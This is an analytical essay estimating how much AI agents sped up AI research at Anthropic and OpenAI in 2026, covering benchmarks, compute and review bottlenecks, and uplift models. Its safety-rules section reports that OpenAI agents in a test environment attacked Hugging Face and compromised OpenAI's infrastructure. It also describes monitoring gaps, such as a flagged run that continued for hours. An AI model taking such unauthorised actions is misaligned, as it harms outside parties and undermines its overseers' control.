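Anthropic's 76% doesn't mean that its agents are better than OpenAI's, because Anthropic sorts tasks by how clearly they are specified and OpenAI sorts them by how long they would take a person. An open-ended task can be short. In Anthropic's example, a routine upgrade was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, and an engineer gave Claude little more than some text and access to the computers. Claude tried one setting at a time until it found the debugging option that caused the crashes, then confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, and Anthropic says it would normally take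 two to three days.

The results also depend on who grades the work. Anthropic has one Claude model judge another's work, and such a judge might be lenient. OpenAI also uses an AI system to classify results, and its September figures leave out tasks whose outcome the system couldn't establish. If vague tasks are more likely both to fail and to end without a clear result, excluding the uncertain cases would make agents look better than they are.

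The success rates also depend on which tasks people delegate. As researchers learn what agents do well, they can choose tasks better, which raises the rate even if the agents stay the same. The Rundown AI notes that this could explain some of OpenAI's improvement. But people who trust their agents more may also give them harder work, which would lower the rate and hide a real improvement. The averages also hide large differences between tasks. Udinmwen reports that OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks that involved inference, the software that runs a finished model.

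OpenAI has announced that it has built an automated "research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The human direction is important, because OpenAI found that, in the period up to July, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful 4–8 hour tasks. An agent that needs one correction in the middle of a day's work still saves most of the day, but only if someone notices the problem soon enough.

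The share of work that Claude "leads", meaning that it does most of the task from a broad prompt, comes closest to describing a whole research organisation. Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, reported in September that this share was 26%. Anthropic weights each task by the human working time it involves and relies partly on Claude's own ratings. Claude may also contribute to much of the other 74%. The share rose from under 1% in six months, which is the strongest reason to distrust a 2025 picture of Anthropic's research. Even so, in August people still led most of the work, or at least shared it closely with Claude.

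### Figures that the companies keep back

Neither OpenAI's September account nor Anthropic's June account covers how long an idea takes to get from proposal to verdict, how many ideas a team drops along the way, or what share of its results the company publishes. Because the last of these is missing, the figures don't test assumptions about publication habits.

The companies know more than they publish. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the nonprofit evaluator METR had unusual access to Anthropic's internal evidence. METR was free to share its highest-level conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to remove information that could help other developers move faster. The public figures are therefore a skewed sample, because Anthropic is most likely to withhold facts that explain how to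 speed up research. Even the full evidence might not settle the matter, since METR says that much of what it saw had several plausible interpretations.

### Other developers

Google has published a figure similar to Anthropic's. In April 2026, its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that AI generated 75% of the company's new code and that engineers approved it, up from 50% the previous autumn. But as EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) explains, the figure covers all new code at Google. Google DeepMind, which develops the company's AI models, is only one part of Google, so its researchers could be well above or below the average. EconoTimes adds that the share for the wider industry has not been measured.

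The numbers from OpenAI and Anthropic can't substitute for missing data on other developers. A developer with fewer chips might have to ration both its agents and its experiments. One that relies on a weaker model would have to correct it more often, and one with looser rules might let agents merge code that nobody has read. It is still mirror imaging to assume that Meta, xAI or a Chinese developer works as Anthropic does, even though the assumption is based on a newer laboratory.

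## Which parts of the research still wait on people, computing power or safety rules?

Agents now write most of Anthropic's code, but its research can still be delayed where it depends on human judgement, computing power or somebody's permission. Experiments with a fixed goal and an automatic score come closest to running without delays.

### Experiments with a fixed goal

Anthropic runs the same test on every model it releases. The model gets code that trains a small AI model and has to make that code run as fast as possible while still passing fixed correctness checks. It rewrites the code, times it and tries again. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make the code 4 times faster.

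The figure of 52 measures the speed of the finished code, though an outsider could easily mistake it for the speed of the research. Anthropic's account doesn't include how long the model worked on the code or how far a person would get in a week. The starting code may also have been easy to improve, whereas engineers have presumably tuned a developer's main training code for years. Still, going from 3 to 52 in eleven months is a very large gain in a kind of work researchers do constantly, and faster code gets more training out of the same chips.

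In a longer project, described in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave agents an open problem in AI safety. The problem is how a weak teacher can get the best out of a strong student, which would matter if people one day have to train AI systems more capable than they are. A small language model was the teacher and a larger one was the student. A score of 0 meant the student did no better than its teacher, and 1 meant it did as well as if it had trained on correct answers.

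Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four known methods and reached 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five days, a combined 800 hours, and reached 0.97. The agents came up with their own ideas, ran the experiments and shared their findings on a forum, at a total cost of about $18,000.

The agents worked under favorable conditions. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a shorter account of the project, the company deliberately chose a problem with a single objective measure of success, which most problems in the field lack. The models were also small enough that each training run took less than two hours.

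People helped by giving each agent a different, rather vague starting point, such as reweighting the training data, because an extra agent adds little if it has the same idea as the others. Without these starting points, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and made much less progress, though they still reached almost three times the human score.

The agents' best method also worked on other tasks, scoring 0.94 in mathematics and 0.47 in coding. But when the researchers tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, the gain was half a point, too little to distinguish from chance. They tried only one method and scored it in a simple way, so a better attempt might have succeeded. The method they tried may not have been the best. Anthropic's summary calls it the most effective, but the method that Wen and colleagues identify had scored 0.78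 in the original experiment.

Anthropic had more success with a large model in August 2026. Claude Sonnet 5 had to correct failures such as deception in an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. In 60 hours it tried more than 50 solutions, and the best closed 65% of the gap to a perfect safety score. The released Opus 4.8, which had gone through Anthropic's own alignment training, closed 72%. So agents' results can carry over to large models, at least when existing benchmarks define success.

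In the wider study of ten kinds of failure, the agents mostly refined published methods. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), the full paper, also reports that giving the agents human-written ideas to start from did not improve their results. For problems with a clear score, these agents may already need less direction than those in the earlier project.

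### Research taste

Research taste is the ability to choose problems, design experiments and interpret their results well. Anthropic thinks people are still better at this than its models. Several groups tried to measure it in 2026.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) separates taste from coding ability by splitting the work between two AI systems. The model under test decides which experiments to run and reads the reports, while a second agent, the same one in every trial, writes and runs all the code. The eight tasks include choosing training data for a language model and making a model resist hostile prompts. Each attempt gets 40 hours of computing on a single H100, a chip that many AI researchers use, and must finish within 120 hours.

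Twenty-four experts also took the researcher's role, at least two per task, with the same coding agent and the same limits. They had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Jaffe and Sherburn paid them to read up on the subject for 4 to 16 hours beforehand, but did not let them use AI to design experiments or interpret results. The best human attempt at each task was the standard for comparison.

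The main measure is how much chip time a researcher needs to reach a given score. If the expert needs 20 hours and the model 10, the model has a compute multiplier of 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier of the 20 models, at 2.3. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37, so it was probably more efficient than the best experts, but the size of its advantage is uncertain. An average attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert. Among leading models, the multiplier has doubled about every 3 months since December 2025, after doubling every 14 months before that.

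The quality of the final results has improved more slowly. Relative to the expert's final result, and ignoring chip time, the models' scores have doubled every 14.6 months since 2023, with no significant break in the trend. Both trends can be right, because progress within an attempt usually slows down. Suppose an expert has 90% of the final score after 20 hours and needs another 20 hours for the rest. A model that is always 11% ahead of the expert reaches the expert's final score in about 20 hours. That gives it a multiplier of 2, although its own final score is only 11% better. The doubling every 3 months therefore describes how soon models reach a level that an expert can also reach. The slower trend is the one to use for measuring how much the results themselves are improving.

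TasteVal may not measure taste in the full sense. Jaffe and Sherburn count choosing the problem as part of taste, but their tasks supply the problem. Every task also has a quick, reliable score, which real research often lacks. When they hid the scoring method in four tasks, Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, but four tasks are too few to rule out chance, and the experts never tried the harder version.

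Models also showed little originality. Of 540 submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn had another model classify, none contained a component new to the literature. But none of the experts' submissions did either, so this may have more to do with the tasks than with the models. A clearer weakness was how models interpreted their results. The strongest experts began by measuring how much the score varied when they repeated an experiment, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Fable 5.1, another Anthropic model, rarely repeated an experiment.

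Anthropic tested models' judgement on its researchers' real work. From sessions between January and March 2026, it picked 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude on an open-ended problem, such as a training run that kept crashing, had gone in an unhelpful direction. Various models saw the session up to that point and proposed a next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session turned out, then judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model of November 2025, won 51% of the time. Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026.

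The 64% figure doesn't mean that Mythos Preview has better judgement than Anthropic's staff, because the test includes only moments when the researcher had gone wrong. It leaves out those when the researcher chose well and the model might have chosen badly. Anthropic acknowledges that the comparison is not like for like and uses it to track how models improve. A gain of 13 percentage points in five months is informative for that purpose.

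Neither test covers the choice of what to work on. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), a separate benchmark, comes closer. It measures how often models agree with experienced researchers about which of two AI safety research proposals is better. Fable 5 agreed on 60% of the 92 pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for another human researcher. Almost all the models scored close to the 50% expected from guessing, including some that do very well on coding tasks. With so few pairs, each model's figure could be off by about 10 points.

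The human preferences are not very reliable either. When researchers first rated the proposals, they agreed with one another 53% of the time. Agreement rose to 68% after they talked in pairs and Baig and colleagues kept only the strongly held judgements. It reached 77% for pairs of proposals with clearly different ratings. Nobody carried out the proposals, so where a model's judgements differed from the researchers', the model's may sometimes have been right.

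In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on whole research projects, using a method they call shadow evaluation. They took the research questions from two papers that were under submission to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and not yet public. For each question, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days and $3,000 for using the model, plus money to rent chips. An author of the original paper then graded the agent's paper like a conference submission.

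The agents did the engineering. They ran hundreds of experiments and repaired almost everything that broke, and people stepped in mainly to fix one software bug, extend the deadline and ask for clearer writing. But the authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after 5. Both agents gave up their most ambitious ideas within ten hours, based on small experiments that could not show whether the ideas worked. AI reviewers pointed out many of the flaws that the human graders later found, and the agents responded by adding caveats. Both agents left more than half of their model budget unspent.

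A developer whose agents worked like this would run many experiments quickly and then wait for a person to notice that the project had taken a wrong turn. Two papers are a small sample, though. The graders also knew that AI had written the submissions, and they had already answered the same questions in their own way. A repeat with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed similarly, but both companies have since released stronger models.

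*How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) reports more favourable results. An AI reviewer gave papers by Claude Code an average score of 5.45, about the same as the 5.42 for human submissions to ICLR, another leading conference. These results are probably more favourable partly because of the choice of reviewer. The most lenient AI reviewer that Kirgis and colleagues used also recommended accepting early drafts of the papers that the human experts rejected.

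Weak taste slows a developer down more if more of its progress needs open-ended research, and Kirgis and colleagues say they do not know how much does. Anthropic argues that most progress is incremental, with researchers scaling something up, seeing what breaks, fixing it and trying again. If so, agents with mediocre taste could still speed up a large part of the work. In autumn 2026, agents were still mainly assistants. According to Globaia's summary of METR's assessment, AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of Anthropic's model training entirely by itself.

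### Waiting for chips and results

Better taste reduces the number of experiments a team needs, but each experiment still takes time. Agents can also make the queue for chips longer. Suppose a team's agents design ten times as many experiments as before, but the developer has only enough chips to run twice as many. Only one in five designs can run, and somebody has to choose which. The agents also need chips themselves. OpenAI calls computing power a "gating factor" that may become more important as other bottlenecks shrink.

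A developer can shorten a training run by spreading it over more chips, but only up to a point, because the chips spend a larger share of their time exchanging results as their number grows.

The hardest delay to remove comes from experiments that depend on earlier ones. Runs in the weak-to-strong project took at most two hours, so an agent had time for about 60 consecutive runs in five days. If each run took three days, as it might with a larger model, the agent would finish one and be partway through the second. A thousand agents could test a thousand ideas in that time, but none could test an idea that built on the results of two earlier rounds. Jaffe and Sherburn likewise distinguish running more experiments in each round, which a larger cluster allows, from running more rounds, which only more time allows. Their multiplier of 2 therefore means that a score is reached in half the time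 on the same chip, not that half as many chips would be enough.

An agent could skip an experiment if it knew the result in advance. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from their tasks. Models have closed about half the gap between the accuracy of a crude forecast, which repeats the previous score, and the best accuracy that random variation allows. On the current trend, they would close 90% of it by October 2030. Closing half the gap saves less than half the waiting time, because the experiments that matter most usually have results that are hard to predict.

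Agents can also keep reasoning while their experiments run. Jaffe and Sherburn tested a version of Opus 5.0 that was required to do this. It used its chip time 1.38 times as efficiently as the ordinary version and cost 53% more, but the interval for the efficiency ratio, 0.86 to 2.18, includes the possibility of no gain.

### The queue for human review

Agents also wait for people. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) cites a statement by Anthropic that Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for human input. Some of that waiting may not slow research. Someone may have several sessions open and answer them in turn, so that one waits while another works, and a session left open overnight may count as waiting when it has nothing left to do. The figure therefore doesn't imply that research would go five times as fast without people.

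The more serious delay arises when agents produce work faster than people can check it. Suppose a team's reviewers can check 50 code changes per day. If *n* changes arrive per day at random times, and some take longer to check than others, the average time to approval in the simplest mathematical model of a queue is 1/(50 − *n*) working days. The formula holds only while *n* is below 50. Above that, the backlog keeps growing.

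| New changes per day | Changes in the queue | Time to approval for a new change |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 1 on average | About 20 minutes |
| 40 | 4 on average | About 50 minutes |
| 49 | 49 on average | 1 working day |
| 60 | 200 after 20 working days, and growing | 4 working days |
| 100 | 1,000 after 20 working days, and growing | 20 working days |

Output can rise from 25 changes a day to 40 with hardly any effect on the wait, so a team may not notice the problem until it is close to the limit. At 100 changes a day, the agents write four times as much as at 25, but the team approves only twice as much. *AI-Native Academia Should Build a Community Verification Layer* (2026), a paper about scientific publishing, uses the term "verification debt" for unchecked claims that pile up in this way. Unchecked experimental results can also pile up inside a company, and colleagues may start to build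 on them.

A developer can shorten the queue by asking people to check less. If an automated reviewer approved 60% of the changes by itself, the same people could keep up with 125 changes a day instead of 50. But they would have to trust its approvals or spend some of their time checking those too. Pistillo and colleagues at Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, expect competition to push companies in this direction until no human remains in the process. If they are right, a company can stop human review from slowing its research whenever it is willing to accept the risk.

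Some queues for human review hardly slow the research. Anthropic's monitoring systems flag about 100,000 transcripts of AI activity per week as possibly harmful, and people read about 50 of them after other AI systems have filtered and summarised the flags. Pistillo and colleagues imagine an incident that leaves 5,000 flags for people to read. At 50 a week this would take almost two years, though they accept that reviewers could probably work faster in an emergency. The agents could keep working in the meantime. A backlog of safety flags therefore mainly means that people find out about problems late, unlike a backlog in code review, which delays research if nobody can use a change before a person approves it.

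### Safety rules

Sometimes a developer stops work that its staff and agents are ready to continue. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a test environment launched a cyberattack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI responded by pausing some training of its latest models. OpenAI later published details showing how the pause affected its use of chips.

On 20 July, OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It temporarily shut down its container service, which provides the sealed-off environments it uses in training, then restored it with significant additional restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. In this kind of training, a model attempts many tasks, and whatever behaviour earns a high score is strengthened. The computing power used for it fell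 sharply while teams adapted. Some experiments on the then unreleased GPT-6 Astra continued between 20 July and 6 August, but most of the chips involved were used to test the new safeguards.

On 7 August, preliminary evidence suggested that Astra might be capable of critical cyberattacks, so OpenAI restricted it to more secure research environments. Over the following week, the chips allocated to Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2%. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of that fall. These percentages imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the chips and that the total allocation fell by only about 2%. The figures cover only the reinforcement learning that OpenAI analysed, and the comparison starts from a period that the July restrictions had already disrupted.

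An outsider who heard only about the 59.2% would think much of OpenAI's research had stopped. The total is just as misleading because it makes the restriction look almost harmless. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, reports "great cost and delays to frontier research". The company's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, and a significant number of other workloads had to wait for engineers to move them to systems that met the new standard. Researchers found other uses for the chips, and some of what they learned may have helped with Astra later, but OpenAI doesn't quantify how much.

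The shift is discouraging for outsiders who want to slow AI development. The Next Web's *OpenAI's chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* treats the nearly unchanged total as a measure of what a restriction achieves, even in a company that wanted it to work. A rule that covers one model may delay that model while other research continues or even gains chips. Extending the rule to all reinforcement learning would leave fewer other uses for the chips.

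Some of the new rules also continue to use computing power or delay work. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power used by the model activity it covers, which leaves fewer chips for experiments. When the monitoring system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. They are supposed to pause the activity if they cannot confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, so a slow human response can stop the work. In practice, stopping can take longer. In one OpenAI incident that Pistillo and colleagues describe, the system flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours.

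## How much does speeding up part of the research speed up the whole?

Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but the research as a whole sped up much less because of delays elsewhere. Estimating the overall gain requires working out how much more researchers achieve with eight times the code, how much sooner research results then arrive, and how much faster the company's models improve as a result. On one reasonable set of assumptions, the models improve about one and a half times as fast as they would without AI's help.

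### Amdahl's law

Under Amdahl's law, the part of a process that isn't sped up limits how much faster the whole can get. If a share *p* of the work is done *s* times as fast, the whole is done 1/((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times as fast.

Suppose agents make half of the work 10 times faster. The other half still takes 50% of the original time and the faster half now takes 5%, so the whole takes 55% and is about 1.8 times as fast. Even if the faster half took no time, the whole would be only twice as fast.

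The limit on the overall speedup depends entirely on how much of the work stays slow. *AI's most important number has never been measured* applies Amdahl's law to knowledge work in general. If people still have to do a fifth of the work, the gain cannot exceed 5x, and if they have to do a tenth, it cannot exceed 10x. According to the essay, nobody has measured the share people have to do, because the published estimates come from studies of how much time people spend on tasks now, which may be more than the work requires.

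Small changes in the automated share of research matter most when people do very little of the work. If agents do 90% of it a hundred times faster, the whole becomes about 9 times as fast. If they do 99%, it becomes about 50 times as fast. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) warns that automating a last human bottleneck could accelerate progress dramatically but hardly change the usual measures of automation. An outsider who saw the automated share rise from 90% to 99% could miss a more than fivefold acceleration.

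Amdahl's law also assumes that every project needs the same amount of each kind of work as before, but researchers change how they work when code becomes quick to produce. For example, they can have agents write every variant of an idea instead of doing some of the thinking about which one to test, so the gain can exceed the law's limit. They can also use the hours saved on coding to study results more carefully. The share of work that AI doesn't speed up can shrink too. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), an economic model of AI research, the share of tasks that only people can do falls as AI improves.

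Other changes make the gain look bigger than it is. People finish many more tasks, but the average task is worth less because some of them, like Claude's 800 fixes at Anthropic, are tasks nobody would have taken on before.

### Four meanings of "productivity uplift"

The question of how much faster AI makes people has several correct answers, because people change what they work on. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, distinguishes four in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* (2026).

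For example, suppose a researcher spends 20 hours a week on coding and 20 on everything else. With agents, the researcher writes eight times as much code in those 20 hours, and the other work stays the same.

| Meaning | Question | Answer in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Current work acceleration | How many times longer would this week's work have taken without AI? | 4.5 |
| Serial labour acceleration | How many times faster would staff have to work at everything, without AI, to be equally productive? | Less than 4.5 |
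| Parallel labour acceleration | How many times as many staff, without AI, would be equally productive? | More than the serial figure |
| Share of work done by AI | What fraction of the work did AI do? | Perhaps 95% of the code |

The first answer is 4.5 because the work would have taken 180 hours without the agents (160 to write the code by hand and 20 for everything else) instead of 40. The serial figure, which is the speedup on all tasks that would be as valuable as the agents, has to be lower. A researcher who worked 4.5 times as fast at everything could do exactly the same work in those 40 hours, but would probably choose to write less code and spend more time on other things because that would be more valuable.

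The parallel figure is higher than the serial one because extra people, who have to coordinate and can't easily divide up steps that depend on one another, are less useful than faster people. The share of work is the hardest figure to interpret. Staff who write only 5% of their code still spend time explaining the task to the agents, checking the result and doing work other than coding, so it would be wrong to conclude from Amdahl's law that they are 20 times as productive.

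Different ways of measuring the speedup can give very different results. In *My picture of the present in AI* (2026), written at the start of April, Greenblatt guessed that AI helped engineers at OpenAI and Anthropic as much as working 1.6 times faster would. The same engineers might correctly say that their current work would take anywhere from 3 to 20 times as long without AI. If these guesses are right, a company could truthfully announce a tenfold gain when its engineers were less than twice as productive.

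The serial figure, also called researcher uplift, is the most useful of the four for estimating research speed, but counting lines of code is much easier for companies.

### From eight times the code to researcher uplift

In July 2026, Thomas Kwa of METR published a note on estimating how much speeding up part of the research speeds up the whole. The note gives his own opinion, and some of his METR colleagues disagree with it.

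Kwa starts with a standard economic formula called Cobb-Douglas, in which a researcher's output is code^*β* × other work^(1 − *β*). Here *β* is the share of working time that went into coding before AI. Kwa sets it at 0.5, roughly the median of what people consider reasonable. If code rises eightfold and other work stays the same, output rises by a factor of 8^0.5, so the researcher uplift is about 2.8.

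The Cobb-Douglas formula assumes that code can replace other research work to a particular degree. Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. Left and right shoes have an elasticity of zero, because more of one is useless without more of the other, while butter and margarine have a high elasticity. Cobb-Douglas fixes the elasticity at 1, but nobody knows the right value for code and other research work. Kwa therefore also uses a more general formula, constant elasticity of substitution (CES), which allows any value.

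Amdahl's law is the version of the constant elasticity of substitution (CES) model with an elasticity of zero, meaning every project needs fixed amounts of code and other work. If coding took half of researchers' time before AI, then under this version they could at most double their number of projects, and so at most double their code. Anthropic's code rose eightfold, so this version cannot be right for Anthropic if coding did take half the time.

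For other elasticities, Kwa works out how much faster coding must have become to produce eight times the code, and what uplift follows.

| Elasticity | Speedup per hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | About 114x | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23x | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 8x | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8x | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2x | 95% | 3.07 |

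The uplift hardly changes with how well code can replace other work, because the amount of code depends on both how fast agents make coding and how much time researchers choose to spend on it. If code is a poor replacement, researchers have little use for more of it and move their hours elsewhere. They can then have written eight times as much only if coding became enormously faster, which frees a lot of time for the rest of the job. If code is a good replacement, they spend nearly the whole week on it, so a modest speedup is enough to explain the eightfold rise.

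They cancel partly by luck. In Kwa's equations, a small change in elasticity around 1 has no effect on the uplift when code has risen by a factor of *e*², or about 7.4, and an eightfold rise is close to that. The method is much less reliable for rises further from 7.4. For the 45-fold rise that Anthropic reportedly reached in the third quarter of 2026, the same equations give an uplift of 3.7 if the elasticity is 0.5 and 12.2 if it is 2.

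A line of code in 2026 may also be worth less than a line in 2024. Kwa considers several reasons.

Some of the rise in Anthropic's code output may come from agents writing longer code. In a METR trial in early 2025, ten developers did some tasks with AI and some without, and their code was about 1.83 times as long when they could use AI. That estimate has a wide range, from 1.22 to 2.57, and the models have changed since. If Anthropic's code is 1.83 times as wordy, real output rose to about 4.4 times the old level, and the uplift falls to 2.09. Kwa doubts that wordiness explains much more than a factor of two. Code per person was already 2.5 times the old level in the last quarter of 2025, when AI probably wrote most of it, and rose to 5.8 and then 8 times over the next two quarters. Later models don't seem to write much longer code than earlier ones, so most of that later rise must have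 another cause.

People may also produce code that is barely useful. Kwa's examples from METR include a tool that diagrams how a project's tasks depend on one another, and a complete reworking of a project's statistics for one check. The CES formula already counts extra code as worth less than the first lines, but it may not reduce the value enough. AI may also have helped less with high-stakes code, which researchers most need to get right. If it helps much more with low-stakes code, Kwa's uplift falls to between 2.33 and 2.66, and adding the wordiness correction lowers it to between 1.84 and 2.08.

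The last problem is that Kwa's equations assume researchers divide their hours in whatever way produces the most research. Some may instead write more code because they enjoy working with agents or because their company encourages it, which would account for part of the eightfold figure.

Kwa still thinks the uplift from coding agents alone is probably over 2, with 2.5 as a reasonable central estimate. If AI also helps researchers get through the non-coding half of their job 1.3 times as fast, the Cobb-Douglas figure rises from 2.83 to 3.22.

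Nate Rush, one of the colleagues who disagree, accepts that an uplift of 2 is plausible but objects to inferring so much from one metric. Rush suggests that the code might be 1.5 times as wordy and that about half of it might have very little value. There would then be roughly 2.5 times as much useful code, and the Cobb-Douglas formula would give an uplift of about 1.6. Rush's figures are guesses too, but they are not extreme, and nobody outside Anthropic can check them. Kwa's calculation is therefore stronger evidence against an uplift of 1 or 8 than for an uplift of 2.8.

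### From researcher uplift to AI progress

If researchers get three times as much done, results arrive less than three times as fast, because experiments also need chips. R&D speedup is how many times faster research results arrive once both labour and experiment compute are counted. Greenblatt estimates it as researcher uplift^0.55 × compute^0.45, where compute is the factor by which experiment compute has grown. The exponents add up to 1 because research would go twice as fast if staff worked twice as fast and had twice as much compute to use in the same time. To isolate the effect of AI, the calculation holds compute constant.

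Models also improve because developers train them with more computing power, which faster research does not directly change. Greenblatt attributes about two-thirds of AI progress to better algorithms and one-third to larger training runs. The AI progress speedup, which is how many times faster models improve from both sources combined, is then 2/3 × R&D speedup + 1/3.

For Anthropic's eightfold code, the whole calculation is:

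- Researcher uplift is 8^0.5 = 2.83.
- R&D speedup is 2.83^0.55 = 1.77.
- AI progress speedup is 2/3 × 1.77 + 1/3 = 1.51.

The table repeats it with Kwa's correction for wordy code and with Rush's guess.

| Real increase in code | Researcher uplift | R&D speedup | AI progress speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8x | 2.83 | 1.77 | 1.51 |
| 4.4x, if code is 1.83 times as wordy | 2.09 | 1.50 | 1.33 |
| 2.5x, Rush's guess | 1.58 | 1.29 | 1.19 |

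Suppose a developer would need 12 months to produce its next big improvement without AI's help. The calculation gives about eight months with that help, or nine if the code is wordy. Someone who thinks nothing has changed still expects 12 months and is off by a factor of 1.5, while someone who takes eightfold code to mean eightfold progress expects six weeks and is off by a factor of more than 5.

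Greenblatt's own guesses are closer to the bottom row. After Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, Greenblatt guessed with low confidence that researcher uplift there was about 1.55. By the formula, that gives an AI progress speedup of about 1.18. Greenblatt made that guess before the eightfold figure came out, so some of the gap between 1.18 and 1.51 may come from real improvement during the spring.

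### Anthropic's doubling threshold

Anthropic's safety policy calls for more caution once automation has sped up AI development enough to compress "two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year", as Chan and colleagues report. In its April 2026 system card for Mythos Preview, which describes the model's abilities and risks, Anthropic wrote that AI's contribution was still "well short of" a sustained doubling of the pace of development.

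That statement is compatible with Kwa's uplift of more than 2, because doubling the pace of progress requires a larger uplift. For research results to arrive twice as fast, uplift^0.55 has to equal 2, so the uplift has to be about 3.5. For models to improve twice as fast, research has to run 2.5 times as fast, because larger training runs supply a third of progress and do not speed up. That requires an uplift of about 5.3. Kwa compares Anthropic's statement with the 3.5 figure, but the 5.3 figure fits better because the company was describing the overall pace of its AI progress. An uplift of 2.83 is too low for either kind of doubling.

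Anthropic also estimated in the system card that doubling the pace of progress would take roughly ten times the uplift it had observed. It had just reported a fourfold gain from a staff poll, so this could mean an uplift of 40. Greenblatt finds that hard to believe. By the formula above, an uplift of 40 would make progress more than 5 times as fast, although he trusts the formula only for increases below about 30-fold. Anthropic may have meant that the poll's figure would have to reach 40, and the poll may not have measured researcher uplift. The company may also have its own model, in which labour matters much less. Outsiders cannot tell, because Anthropic has not published its method.

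The 45-fold figure for the third quarter is not enough to establish whether Anthropic has crossed its threshold. It is above both relevant levels in the Cobb-Douglas version of Kwa's model, where code has to increase about 12-fold to double the speed of research and 28-fold to double AI progress. But much of the latest jump probably came from a change in the kind of code, and for a 45-fold increase Kwa's method gives very different answers for different elasticities.

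The threshold also covers only the speedup that AI causes, and computing power is growing quickly too. Kwa calculates that if a developer's compute rose eightfold in two years and researcher uplift reached 3.5, research would go about 5 times as fast, although AI's help would account for only a doubling. That probably overstates how fast results would arrive, because new ideas get harder to find. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) points out that industries from agriculture to semiconductors have needed ever more research effort just to keep progress steady. Some of the extra compute would likewise go toward keeping AI progress steady.

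### Can labour replace computing power?

The least certain number in the calculation is the exponent of 0.55, which represents how much research depends on labour rather than compute. Greenblatt also considers 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible. An uplift of 2.83 makes AI progress 1.71 times as fast with an exponent of 0.7, but only 1.24 times as fast with 0.3. Doubling the speed of AI progress takes an uplift of 3.7 with the higher exponent and 21 with the lower one. Anthropic's apparent estimate of 40 is less strange if the true exponent is low.

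Some evidence favours a low exponent for labour. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, infer it from how developers spend their research money. If a company spends sensibly, the last dollar for chips buys as much progress as the last dollar for salaries, and each input's share of spending equals its exponent. They put compute's share at about two-thirds, which leaves about one-third for labour. With an exponent of one-third, an eightfold increase in code output speeds up AI progress by a factor of 1.28.

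A guess by a researcher on Google DeepMind's Gemini team leads to nearly the same number. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* quotes the researcher, who thought that ten times the compute would make the program "maybe five times faster". That implies an exponent of 0.7 for compute and, if the two exponents add up to 1, 0.3 for labour. The guess was offhand, but the researcher had seen how a large developer uses its chips.

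Even with the right exponent, Greenblatt's formula may be wrong for very large changes, because it is also Cobb-Douglas and so assumes that enough extra labour can always make up for a shortage of compute. If the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute is below 1, scarce compute eventually caps the speed of progress, however many agents a developer runs.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure this elasticity at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Chips became much cheaper relative to staff over that period. A company that can easily replace people with chips should respond by buying many more chips per employee. From how strongly the four companies did this, Whitfill and Wu estimated an elasticity of 2.58, which means compute and labour replace each other easily.

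Whitfill and Wu then stopped counting raw units of computing power and counted how many large experiments a company could afford. Raw computing power may be the wrong measure because researchers need to test ideas on models nearly as large as the best ones, and those keep growing. Large experiments had become more expensive relative to staff, and the estimated elasticity dropped to −0.10. A negative value makes no sense in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that labour cannot replace large experiments at all.

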